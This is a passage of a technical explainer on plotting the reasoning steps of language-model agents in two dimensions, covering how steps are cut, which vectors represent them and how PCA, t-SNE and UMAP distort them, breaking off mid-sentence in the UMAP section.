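# Plotting the reasoning steps of a language-model agent in two dimensions so that people can inspect them

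## What it means to plot a reasoning step

A plot of reasoning steps is a two-dimensional picture of how a language model worked on a task. Each dot represents one step, and a line joins the dots in the order the model produced the steps, so a whole run appears as a path. The position of each dot comes from a long list of numbers, computed either inside the model or from the text it wrote. Developers and researchers make these plots to compare many runs at once and to find the few that deserve a close reading.

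### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model is a program that continues a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its integer position in a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the smallest version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released model.

For each token the model looks up a starting vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers: 4,096 of them in this version of Llama 3. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. Each layer adds two things to it, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out:

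new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, but after some layers its hidden state can differ depending on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

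After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds and produces about 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers. Anyone plotting the answer has to decide which of these to keep. Even someone who settles on layer 20 must also choose where in the layer to record the vector, since there are several possible points. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post with worked examples, uses six.

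### The agent loop

Many models write out intermediate work, called chain of thought, before they answer. An agent also has tools, such as a search engine or a command line. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the pattern that many agents follow. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search query. The surrounding software carries out the action and appends the result, called an observation, to the text. The model then continues from there. A thought only adds to the text, but an action can also change the outside world, and its observation contains words that the model did not write. A sudden jump in the plotted path may therefore come from the content of a tool result and have little to do with the model's reasoning.

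The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent. If the accumulated text outgrows the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, the software replaces the older material with a shorter stand-in.

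An agent run is the whole sequence of thoughts, tool calls and tool results, from the task to the end. A reasoning step is one unit of that sequence, which may be a sentence, a numbered step, or a thought followed by a tool call. Someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) told the model to begin each step of a mathematics problem with the word "Step". When they left the format open, the model still did so in 64.5 per cent of its answers. The rest came as paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text, and the researchers had to find the step boundaries in these themselves.

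### From a step to a dot

A step vector is whichever vector the maker of the plot has chosen to stand for a step. Three kinds are common:

- A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from the written text of the step, in such a way that passages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
- A hidden state comes from the working model itself, at one token and one layer; Sun and colleagues take the token just before each "Step" marker.
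- A list of scores for candidate answers records how likely the model rates each possible answer after the steps so far, which is the approach of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*.

A run's trajectory is the sequence of its step vectors. These vectors lie in the original space, which has as many dimensions as each vector has numbers. A projection is a rule that gives each step vector a position in two or three dimensions, and the plot shows those positions.

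A small invented example shows how text becomes dots. Suppose an agent takes four steps to repair a program that fails one test. Each step's vector has three made-up numbers, whereas real ones have hundreds or thousands. A crude projection keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

| Step | What the agent writes and does | Step vector | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that the test expects 10 and gets 9; opens the file | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) |
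| 2 | Notes that a loop stops one item early; edits the loop | (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| 3 | Decides to check the repair; runs the test, which passes | (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 4 | Tells the user that the program works | (0.1, 0.9, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) |

On the plot, the path climbs from the lower right to the upper left, and the dots for steps 2 and 3 almost touch, at 0.1 apart. A viewer would conclude that very little happened between the edit and the test. In the original space, however, those two steps are about 0.81 apart, the longest move of the run (the other two are about 0.65 and 0.44). The projection turned the longest move into the shortest because most of the change was in the number it dropped. Practical projections use much better methods to select what to keep, but a two-dimensional picture cannot preserve every distance among vectors with thousands of dimensions.

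Directions such as "left" and "up" have no meaning by themselves. The method for making the vectors doesn't tie upward movement to progress towards a repair, although the example could be read that way. To justify that reading, one would need to compare many runs or add anchors, which are reference points with a known meaning placed among the steps.

### Why people want such plots

One reason to plot reasoning steps is that reading them takes a long time. Zhou and colleagues observe that people debug a model's reasoning mostly by reading it. They assume 30 seconds a run, so 100 runs take 50 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 runs would take more than 80 hours. The 30 seconds is illustrative rather than measured, and it fits a short written answer better than an agent run with hundreds of tool calls, which would take much longer to read. Zhou and colleagues also say that someone who has read many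 runs still has to summarize what they have in common, and that such summaries tend to be subjective and can be biased.

Reading a run can reveal problems that a plot may not show. Yao and colleagues took 200 runs on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, half from ReAct and half from plain chain of thought, and labelled by hand how each had succeeded or failed. They attributed 47 per cent of the ReAct failures to reasoning errors and 23 per cent to searches that returned nothing useful. One frequent error was a loop, in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A loop might well show up on a plot as a path that keeps returning to the same spot. A failed search probably would not show up, and even if it did, nobody could identify it from the dots alone. A plot is therefore best used to choose which runs to read, with the text of each step close at hand.

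Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, considered the raw record of an agent run a poor format for human analysis and oversight. To make runs easier to read, they built a viewer that shows each run as a series of turns, each with its thought, action and observation. The viewer helps with a single run, but it helps less with a thousand runs, where a plot has more to offer.

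### Where the plots came from

The basic idea dates back to at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, a standard kind of projection, to the hidden states of a small neural network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the early work in the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms.

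General-purpose viewers came later. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) presented a web application for viewing any collection of embeddings, meaning items that a model represents as points in a space of many dimensions. The engineers and researchers they consulted at their organisation wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, find clusters, and find meaningful directions, such as the one from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman". One of their pictures shows 35,000 phrases common in emails. *WizMap* (2023) lists a series of successors, some of which can show billions of points in a browser. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) displays 196,630 wine reviews and lets the user select and read any of them.

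These tools mostly show clouds of separate items, such as wine reviews, that have no set order. In a plot of reasoning, the order of the points is much of what makes it interesting. Work of this kind on language models accelerated in 2025. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) follows hidden states from sentence to sentence along roughly 9,800 trajectories from eight models. It finds that 40 dimensions capture about half of the variance (the total spread of the vectors), so a two-dimensional plot leaves out a good deal. Zhou and colleagues released *Landscape of Thoughts* in the same year and describe it as the first landscape visualisation tool for reasoning trajectories. In 2026, Sun and colleagues plotted the hidden states between numbered steps.

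### Probes and AUC

Much of the evidence about these plots is numerical, and many of the numbers come from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's hidden states, such as the number of the current step or whether the final answer will be correct. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account. A probe is usually linear, which means it computes a score from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples and then test the probe on new ones. Because a linear probe is so simple, good performance suggests that the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

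A common measure of that performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC, or AUC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off on the score, how many cases the probe flags rightly against how many it flags wrongly. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct run a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The correct run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Always guessing the more common outcome can produce high accuracy but not a high AUC. If 85 per cent of a model's answers are correct, a classifier that labels every answer "correct" has 85 per cent accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

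Sun and colleagues used the measure on school mathematics problems. A linear classifier given only the early steps predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an average AUC of about 0.63, which they call "only modestly above chance". With the late steps, it reached 0.87 at the best layer. The researchers had compressed the late-step features to 128 dimensions, still far more than the two in a plot, so the result does not show that a person could sort the runs equally well by looking at a plot.

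### Three questions to ask of any plot

A pattern in the plot may be an artefact, meaning that it comes from the method and not from the model's reasoning. In the invented run above, for example, the projection alone made a large change look small. The usual safeguard is a null comparison, which means making the same plot, or computing the same statistic, from data known to lack the pattern, such as runs with shuffled labels. Rai and colleagues warn that people can overgeneralise from any kind of visualisation, and they want further experiments to support any claim based on one.

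Belinkov asks whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it, and the question applies equally to plots. Researchers train a probe separately, after the model itself has been trained. The probe's success shows that the hidden states contain some information, but the model may reach its answer without using it.

Smilkov and colleagues asked their coworkers what they wanted to do with embeddings, and *Embedding Atlas* compares its features with those of other tools and reports how fast it draws. Neither measures whether people with a plot find more faults, or draw fewer false conclusions, than people who only read the text.

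## Choosing and preparing the vector that stands for a step

Before projecting the vectors into two dimensions, the maker of a plot has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, which vector to record for each step, and how to handle vectors of very different lengths. Each decision can create or remove patterns in the plot.

### Where to cut the text

Researchers do not agree on what a reasoning step is. *TRACES* (2026) lists four common ways to divide a model's output: into tokens or sentences, at blank lines between paragraphs, at special markers that the model is prompted to write, or by using a second model to divide the text. Blank lines seem to be the most popular, probably because reasoning models produce them without being prompted to.

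Splitting reasoning at blank lines rarely leaves two thoughts in one step, but it often divides a single thought. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), researchers sampled 200 blank lines from each of two collections of reasoning and had three language models vote on whether the meaning shifted at each one. It shifted in 33.5 per cent of cases in one collection and 28.0 per cent in the other. Between the beginning and the end of a single paragraph, it shifted in only 2.5 and 1.0 per cent of cases. About two thirds of the cuts therefore fall inside a continuing thought, which then appears on the plot as several points. The number of points depends partly on how the model formats its text.

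More paragraphs appear mixed under a finer test. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labels each paragraph by the kinds of mental process it contains, and 82.2 per cent contain exactly one. In a sample of 100 chains of thought, cutting at sentences instead of paragraphs raised the share of single-process units from 73.2 to 89.0 per cent, but it also raised the average number of units per chain from 112 to 182. The extra dots make a plot harder to read, and many of them stand for sentences that mean little by themselves.

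Another approach is to look for words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. *When2Think* (2026) uses two levels, where such words open a new "thought" and each thought contains several smaller steps. A plot could show both levels, for instance by giving all the steps of one thought the same colour. A program can find such words fairly easily. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a test of simple word matching on 545 answers to difficult science questions. Of the pieces it produced, 91.5 per cent matched the way GPT-5 Mini had cut the same text, and nearly all the rest needed a further split. This comparison measures agreement with another model, not with people. Each model also needs its own word list, and the researchers did not test the method on coding tasks.

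Explicit markers give the cleanest boundaries, but they change what the model writes. Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states from marked and free-format answers and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Probes trained on the marked answers could still identify the step number in the free-format ones, so much of the information survived the change of format. But a plot that mixes the two formats could show two clusters that reflect only the difference in prompts.

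Another option is to sample hidden states at fixed intervals, regardless of where steps begin and end, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) does every 10 tokens. This removes the influence of layout, but a dot no longer represents something a person would read as a unit, which is a serious drawback in a plot meant to lead people back to the text.

In an agent run, a thought and its tool call already form a natural step, and only very long thoughts need further cutting. It helps to draw the plot a second time with the text cut differently. If a pattern appears when the text is cut into paragraphs but disappears when it is cut into sentences, the cutting probably produced it. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence that any method of cutting is right, and repeats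 its analysis with other cuts for that reason.

### Text embeddings

A text embedding is the easiest vector to obtain. It requires only the written step, so it works for both open and closed models. Steps about the same file or equation tend to land near each other, which helps viewers see what the agent was working on at each point.

Because of the same tendency, the path may hardly move when an agent reverses its diagnosis. "The loop stops one item early" and "The loop does not stop one item early" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their vectors can lie close together even though the claims contradict each other. The same deduction may also land in two distant places if the model writes it once in algebra and once in prose. The severity of these problems depends on the embedding model. A builder can check it quickly by embedding a dozen contradictory pairs from real runs and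 comparing their distances with the distances between unrelated steps.

An embedding also reflects only the text that goes into it, and a step such as "Now the same for the second case" has almost no content of its own. Embedding each step together with the preceding ones would supply context, but the texts embedded for neighbouring dots would then mostly overlap, and that overlap alone would make the path look smooth.

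### Hidden states from one token or from all of them

A hidden state can draw on everything earlier in the text, so the vector for a step like "Now the same for the second case" can reflect what "the same" refers to. The vector may also contain information that the model has computed but not written down. Hidden states can be collected after the model has finished writing, because running the full transcript through the same model once yields essentially the same hidden states for every token.

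A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a step is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole step. But that token is often a full stop or a line break, and the model also uses its vector to predict what comes next. Two steps may therefore lie close together simply because a formula follows both. This is less of a problem for the tokens that Sun and colleagues record, because the same word, "Step", follows nearly all of them, but it remains a problem in ordinary text, where steps end in many different ways.

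Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a step makes the result depend less on any single token. But every token gets equal weight, so if a step contains 180 tokens of copied code and a 20-token decision, the average will mostly describe the code. Averaging can also lose the order of the words. *A*-Thought-V2* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, replaces some steps with the average of their tokens' starting vectors. No layer has mixed information between the tokens yet, so the same tokens in a different order would give the same average. Averages from later layers keep more of the order because attention has added information from earlier tokens to each token's vector.

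Hidden states also vary with a token's position in the text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* shows this for two older models. In GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position, the positions formed a clear curve in every view plotted. In LLaMa-7B, which encodes position differently, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud. The researchers could not tell whether the position scheme caused this or the hidden states became more alike as the text grew longer. Either way, a path of hidden states may move across a plot partly because the text is getting longer.

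### The spectral embedding

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a way to use all the tokens in a step without averaging them. They prompted three small models to reason step by step, cut the answers at markers such as "Step 1:", and reduced each final-layer hidden state to 128 numbers. Let Xₜ be the table of these numbers for step t, with one row per token. The calculation starts with G₁ = X₁ᵀX₁ and continues:

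Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + XₜᵀXₜ

Eₜ = (λ₁, λ₂, …, λ₆₄)

The λs are the 64 largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix Gₜ, and the step vector Eₜ lists them in descending order. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along one of their main directions. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026), which reuses the method, defines the matrix as XXᵀ instead, whose entries compare pairs of tokens. Both forms have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

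Suppose the first step has two tokens, with the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1). The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. If both tokens pointed the same way, as (3, 0) and (1, 0) do, the eigenvalues would be 10 and 0. The embedding therefore captures how widely the tokens spread over different directions, but not which directions those are. For example, the vectors (0, 3) and (1, 0) also give 9 and 1. So two steps on unrelated subjects can have identical embeddings if their tokens spread out to the same degree.

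The eigenvalues of the running sum never shrink, whatever the model writes. For example, if the second step has the tokens (2, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues rise from 9 and 1 to 13 and 2. The vector therefore partly reflects the order of the steps and the amount of text so far.

This makes it harder to interpret what Yu and colleagues found. They sorted the step vectors into five clusters, which looked well separated in a plot. For one model answering questions about social situations, the steps in the five clusters came, on average, at about positions 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 3.1 and 6.5 in the answer. Yu and colleagues took the clusters to be stages of reasoning, such as framing the problem and evaluating the options. But growing eigenvalues alone would produce some ordering of this kind. The labels also fit the order poorly, since "answer synthesis" comes third and "scenario description" comes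 fourth. Computing the eigenvalues for each step separately, without the running sum, would show whether the clusters still appear.

### Which layer to use

Early layers mostly represent individual words, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Researchers who want a representation between these two usually use the middle layers, but nobody has defined where the middle begins. For LLaMa-7B, whose blocks are numbered 0 to 31, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* uses blocks 6 to 27 and describes these limits as somewhat arbitrary.

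The right layer depends on what the plot should show. In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, a probe could recognise the first step with over 99 per cent accuracy at every layer. Accuracy for the fifth step started at 58 to 77 per cent at the lowest layer, depending on how the model had been trained, and passed 90 per cent only after layer 6. Predicting whether the final answer would be correct worked best at layer 29, close to the end. A plot from layer 3 might therefore mix together later steps that separate well at layer 20.

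Someone who draws a plot for each of 32 layers and publishes the most striking one may have picked out a coincidence. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of runs and draw the plot from another. Using several layers also helps. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* takes five evenly spaced layers, which in a 32-layer model would be 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31, and reports the median of each statistic. For plots, which have no median, one can put the five layers side by side and look for patterns that recur.

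### What closed models allow

Hidden states are available only to people who can run the model themselves. Developers using the main commercial models cannot get the full written reasoning either.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states in its November 2026 version that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model. Newer models return empty thinking text without that request, and some models may refuse to spell out their reasoning in the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also stated in June 2026 that raw reasoning is hidden and summaries are available on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, also from June, each thought comes with an encrypted signature and an optional summary, which may be empty. Developers can send the encrypted material back to the model in later calls, but they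 can't read it or turn it into meaningful vectors.

Open-weight models are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full reasoning of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Anyone can run the model, so its hidden states are available too.

For a closed model, a builder can embed only the text of the summaries, the visible messages and the tool calls. The dots then reflect how the summarizing model worded the reasoning and split it into paragraphs, and a long detour may shrink to a single sentence. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so a builder could at least use that number to set the dot's size. A builder should remove empty thinking blocks before plotting, because an embedding model would normally give every empty text the same vector, and the run would appear to keep returning to one place.

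### Reading one model's text with another

If the full text is available but the agent's weights aren't, one can run the text through a different, open model and record that model's hidden states. These vectors describe how the second model processes the text, which may differ from how the agent's model produced it.

Xu and colleagues work in this way. They use a small Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to read mathematical reasoning that another model wrote. After projecting the question, the steps and the solution into three dimensions, they compute an angle for each step:

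θₙ = arccos( zₙ · z₀ / (|zₙ| |z₀|) )

Here zₙ is the move from the previous step to step n, and z₀ is the straight line from the question to the solution. A small angle between them means the step heads towards the solution, and an angle near 180 degrees means it heads away. Xu and colleagues keep the small-angle steps as text and compress the others.

Xu and colleagues then compared extractors with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The distribution of angles shifted slightly with extractor size, so a fixed threshold such as 90 degrees is not quite equivalent across extractors. The models they trained on the compressed reasoning performed about equally well with every extractor, and the researchers concluded that the method is not very sensitive to extractor size.

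That is only weak reassurance for someone making a plot, because the distribution of angles contains very little information. The table compares the shares that Xu and colleagues report with those expected from random directions in three dimensions.

| Angle | Share of steps (Xu and colleagues) | Share for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| 30–60° | 18.5% | 18.3% |
| 60–90° | 24.7% | 25.0% |
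| 90–120° | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| 120–150° | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| 150–180° | 7.0% | 6.7% |

The two columns are almost identical, so two extractors could produce nearly the same distribution while disagreeing about almost every individual step. The angles may still mean something for single steps, because when Xu and colleagues assigned them at random, the trained model's answers were about 8 per cent longer and somewhat less accurate. But anyone who swaps one extractor for another should compare their results step by step.

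### Vectors of very different lengths

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and it varies widely among hidden states. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports measurements on LLaMa-7B and on what it calls GPT-2 Large, although the twelve blocks it describes match the smallest GPT-2. In the middle layers of both models, the first token's hidden state was far longer than all the others. In LLaMa-7B, this happened with most of the vocabulary when placed first, so the cause is the position rather than a particular word. For the remaining tokens, length increased gradually from layer to layer, jumped in the last block, and dropped after the final normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before it predicts the next token.

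A single very long vector can squeeze the other points in a plot together. Suppose 99 vectors have length 10 and one has length 1,000. The long vector's squared length is 1,000,000, which is 99 per cent of the total, since the squared lengths of the others add up to 9,900. The first principal component, computed without centring, is the direction that captures as much of the total squared length as possible, so it points almost exactly along the long vector. On that axis, the long vector's dot lies at about 1,000 and the other 99 lie between −10 and 10, in 2 per cent of the width. Centring, which means subtracting the average vector first, barely helps. If the other vectors roughly cancel out, the long one still lies about 990 from the average.

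Most plots of reasoning steps leave out the first token because it belongs to the prompt. A first token can still be included if the prompt has its own dot, or if the builder feeds each step to the model separately, which gives every step a first token. Averaging the vectors in a step does not remove the first token's influence. In a step of 100 tokens, a first-token vector of length 1,000 contributes a component of length 10 to the average, which is about as long as an ordinary token's vector.

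The growth in vector length across layers matters mainly when vectors from several layers are plotted together, because the later ones will dominate. It can also cause confusion about the "last layer", since one program may record it before the final normalisation and another after, and the lengths will differ a great deal.

The blog post used two remedies. It often left out the first token, and for many plots it also scaled every vector to unit length by dividing it by its length. Scaling keeps only the direction: (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). If the model uses length to represent something, such as how strongly a feature is present, that information is lost. Scaling also gives a tiny vector, whose direction may be mostly noise, the same weight as any other. It doesn't correct for vectors that point in unusual directions, and some of these still distorted the post's nonlinear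 plots.

Measuring distances with and without vector length can test whether the loss matters. Sun and colleagues did this for the move from the last step to the final answer. The ordinary distance averaged 115 for correct answers and 102 for incorrect ones, while the cosine distance, which ignores length, averaged 0.35 and 0.29. The average was higher for correct answers on both measures. If the difference had appeared only in the ordinary distance, a plot of unit vectors would have hidden it.

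A milder option is to divide all the vectors from one layer by that layer's average vector length, leaving out the first token. This makes the layers comparable but keeps the differences in length within each layer. For the spectral embedding, dividing the eigenvalues by their sum removes their overall growth from step to step, though later vectors still include everything that came before.

The table compares the four vectors. If a task has a fixed set of possible answers, a list of scores for those answers can also serve as the vector.

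| Step vector | Access needed | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | The written steps, or summaries of them | One call to a separate, often small model per step | Anything the model did not write; contradictions in similar words; earlier context |
| Hidden state of the last token | Model weights and the full text | One pass over the transcript; 4,096 numbers per step in the smallest Llama 3 | Details that do not reach the last token; hard to separate from formatting and the next word |
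| Average of hidden states | Model weights and the full text | The same pass, using every token's vector | Short but decisive phrases in long steps; some of the word order |
| Spectral embedding | Model weights and the full text | The same pass plus an eigenvalue calculation; 64 numbers per step | The subject of the step; hard to separate from step order and text length |

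## Projecting the vectors to two dimensions

A projection reduces each step's vector from thousands of numbers to two. The usual methods are principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE. They preserve different features of the data, so the same runs can look quite different depending on the method.

None of these methods needs the order of the steps. The software places all the dots first, then draws the lines between them. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, worked this way with small models that reason in hidden states instead of words. They put the states from all the runs into one table, projected it all at once, and then split it back into runs to draw the paths. They used the projections only for viewing and calculated every measurement, such as the length of a move, from the original vectors.

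### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions in which the step vectors vary most. For n step vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the calculation has four parts:

1. Subtract the average vector μ from every step vector (centring).
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. Each eigenvector v is a direction, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the steps along that direction.
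4. Use the two directions with the largest eigenvalues as axes, so that step i has the position (v₁·(xᵢ − μ), v₂·(xᵢ − μ)).

The share of the variance that the plot keeps is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Two dots in a PCA plot can be closer together than their vectors are, but never further apart. Groups that do not overlap in the plot therefore do not overlap in the original space either. Groups that do overlap in the plot may still be separate in the original space, because they may differ in a direction that the plot leaves out. PCA is better at keeping dissimilar points apart than at keeping very similar ones together (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008, *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*), and it does poorly when the points lie on a curved surface.

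PCA has few settings. Some analyses skip the centring, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* does so to preserve the position of the origin. The choice of which components to plot matters more. The paper computes six components and plots all 15 possible pairs, and the long tail of early positions in LLaMa-7B is not visible in pairs of later components.

### Keeping 93 per cent and losing the answer

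The directions in which the steps vary most may be unrelated to what the viewer wants to know. Suppose a builder plots the last step of 1,000 runs, half right and half wrong. Each step vector has three uncorrelated coordinates. The first reflects the subject of the task and has a variance of 9, and the second reflects the length of the text and has a variance of 4. The third is +1 in every right run and −1 in every wrong one, so its variance is 1. Right and wrong runs have the same spread of values on the first two coordinates.

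The covariance matrix has 9, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are the three coordinate axes. PCA keeps the first two, which hold (9 + 4)/14 of the variance, or 93 per cent. The right and wrong runs are completely mixed together in the resulting plot, even though every run could be classified correctly using the third axis, which PCA discards because it holds only 7 per cent of the variance.

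Rescaling each coordinate to a variance of 1 does not solve the problem, because all three eigenvalues are then equal and random variation in the sample determines which directions become the axes. Plotting the first component against the third would work here, but real data have far more pairs of components to choose from. In the hidden states that need 40 dimensions to capture about half of the variance, the first 40 components form 780 pairs, too many to look through.

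### Choosing an axis for a known property

If the viewer already knows which property matters, a probe can supply the axis. A linear probe has a weight vector w, and the position of a hidden state h along it is:

s = w·(h − μ) / |w|

In the example above, a good probe would have weights close to (0, 0, 1), and the right and wrong runs would fall at +1 and −1 respectively. For a second axis, the builder can subtract each vector's component along w and run PCA on the remainder. The plot then shows the chosen property on one axis and the largest remaining source of variation on the other.

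Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an axis of this kind in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*. They sampled eight answers to each of 60 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and kept the 15 problems with four right and four wrong answers. That left 120 reasoning traces, all from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They ran the traces through smaller Qwen3 models, recorded the activity of the feed-forward neurons at the last token before the final answer, and trained a probe to predict correctness from that activity. They then projected hidden states onto the direction of the neurons that were most informative for the probe. The average curve for successful traces stayed higher, while the curve for failed traces fluctuated more and drifted downwards.

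A gap between right and wrong traces on such an axis counts as evidence only if the plotted traces were not used to find the axis. The probe used 131,072 numbers per trace and had 96 traces, four fifths of the total, available for training. A vector w separates these perfectly if it gives +1 for each right trace and −1 for each wrong one. Finding w means solving 96 equations with 131,072 unknowns, which almost always have a solution, even if traces are labelled right or wrong at random. The gap would therefore appear among the training traces whether or not the model represents correctness. Dong and colleagues penalised large weights, which restrains the fit but does not remove the problem.

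They don't state whether they trained the probe on the traces in their plot, so their test results are better evidence than the plot. On the held-out AIME traces, the AUC was 0.76 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for the 4-billion-parameter one. But the held-out set was a fifth of 120 traces, which is only 24. With 12 right and 12 wrong, the standard error is about 0.10, so the true AUC could be from slightly above chance to nearly perfect.

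Dong and colleagues divided the traces into training and test sets at random, which almost certainly put answers to the same problem in both. Correct answers to a problem are all the same number, so a probe that reads the last token before the answer might learn to recognise that number. Holding out whole problems prevents this. The builder should also select the neurons using only the training set, since choosing them by their link with correctness is already a form of fitting.

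A simpler axis runs from the average vector of the wrong runs to the average vector of the right ones. Dong and colleagues used such differences in averages to choose which neurons to alter, because they found probe weights too sensitive to which features were selected. This axis needs new data as much as a probe does.

### t-SNE

PCA and probe axes are linear, so they flatten curved shapes. t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE are instead designed to keep steps that are close in the original space close in the plot, but they may stretch or shrink long distances.

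In t-SNE, the software first converts distances into probabilities. The probability that step i would pick step j as its neighbour is:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all steps except i. The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood reaches, and the user controls it through the perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours. Suppose a step has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, and σ is 1. The probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 1.6, because the second neighbour counts for much less than the first. The software adjusts σᵢ separately for each step until every step has the perplexity the user chose, typically between 5 and 50. Steps in crowded regions get a small σ and isolated steps a large one, so a t-SNE plot preserves little information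 about how densely the steps were packed originally.

The software then averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, and computes a similar quantity for the dots:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Here yᵢ is the position of dot i, and the sum covers all pairs of different dots. The dots start at random positions near the centre, and the software moves them little by little to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

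KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. A plot therefore doesn't have enough room for all the points at moderate distances, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. The formula for q solves this by falling off more slowly with distance than the one for p, so the software can place those points much further out without a large penalty.

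The divergence penalises a plot heavily for separating close neighbours but only lightly for putting distant steps near each other. The gaps between clusters therefore don't reliably reflect the original distances, and some clusters may not exist in the original data. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* calls such images "tempting to misread".

In one test, van der Maaten and Hinton used photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles in a full circle, and gave the software no information about their order. For many objects, the photographs formed a closed loop. When an object looked similar from the front and the back, the loop bent so that the two views lay near each other. An agent's path might bend in the same way if two distant stages of the work have similar vectors.

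Before running t-SNE, "Visualizing Data using t-SNE" uses PCA to reduce the data to 30 dimensions, which saves time and removes some noise. The computation required by standard t-SNE grows with the square of the number of points, and the paper describes it as infeasible for many more than 10,000. 10,000 points would cover only 50 agent runs of 200 steps each, although later versions use approximations to handle more.

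### UMAP

UMAP scales better. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it in two phases: build a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lay the graph out on the page. For each step i, the software finds the k nearest steps and gives each link a weight:

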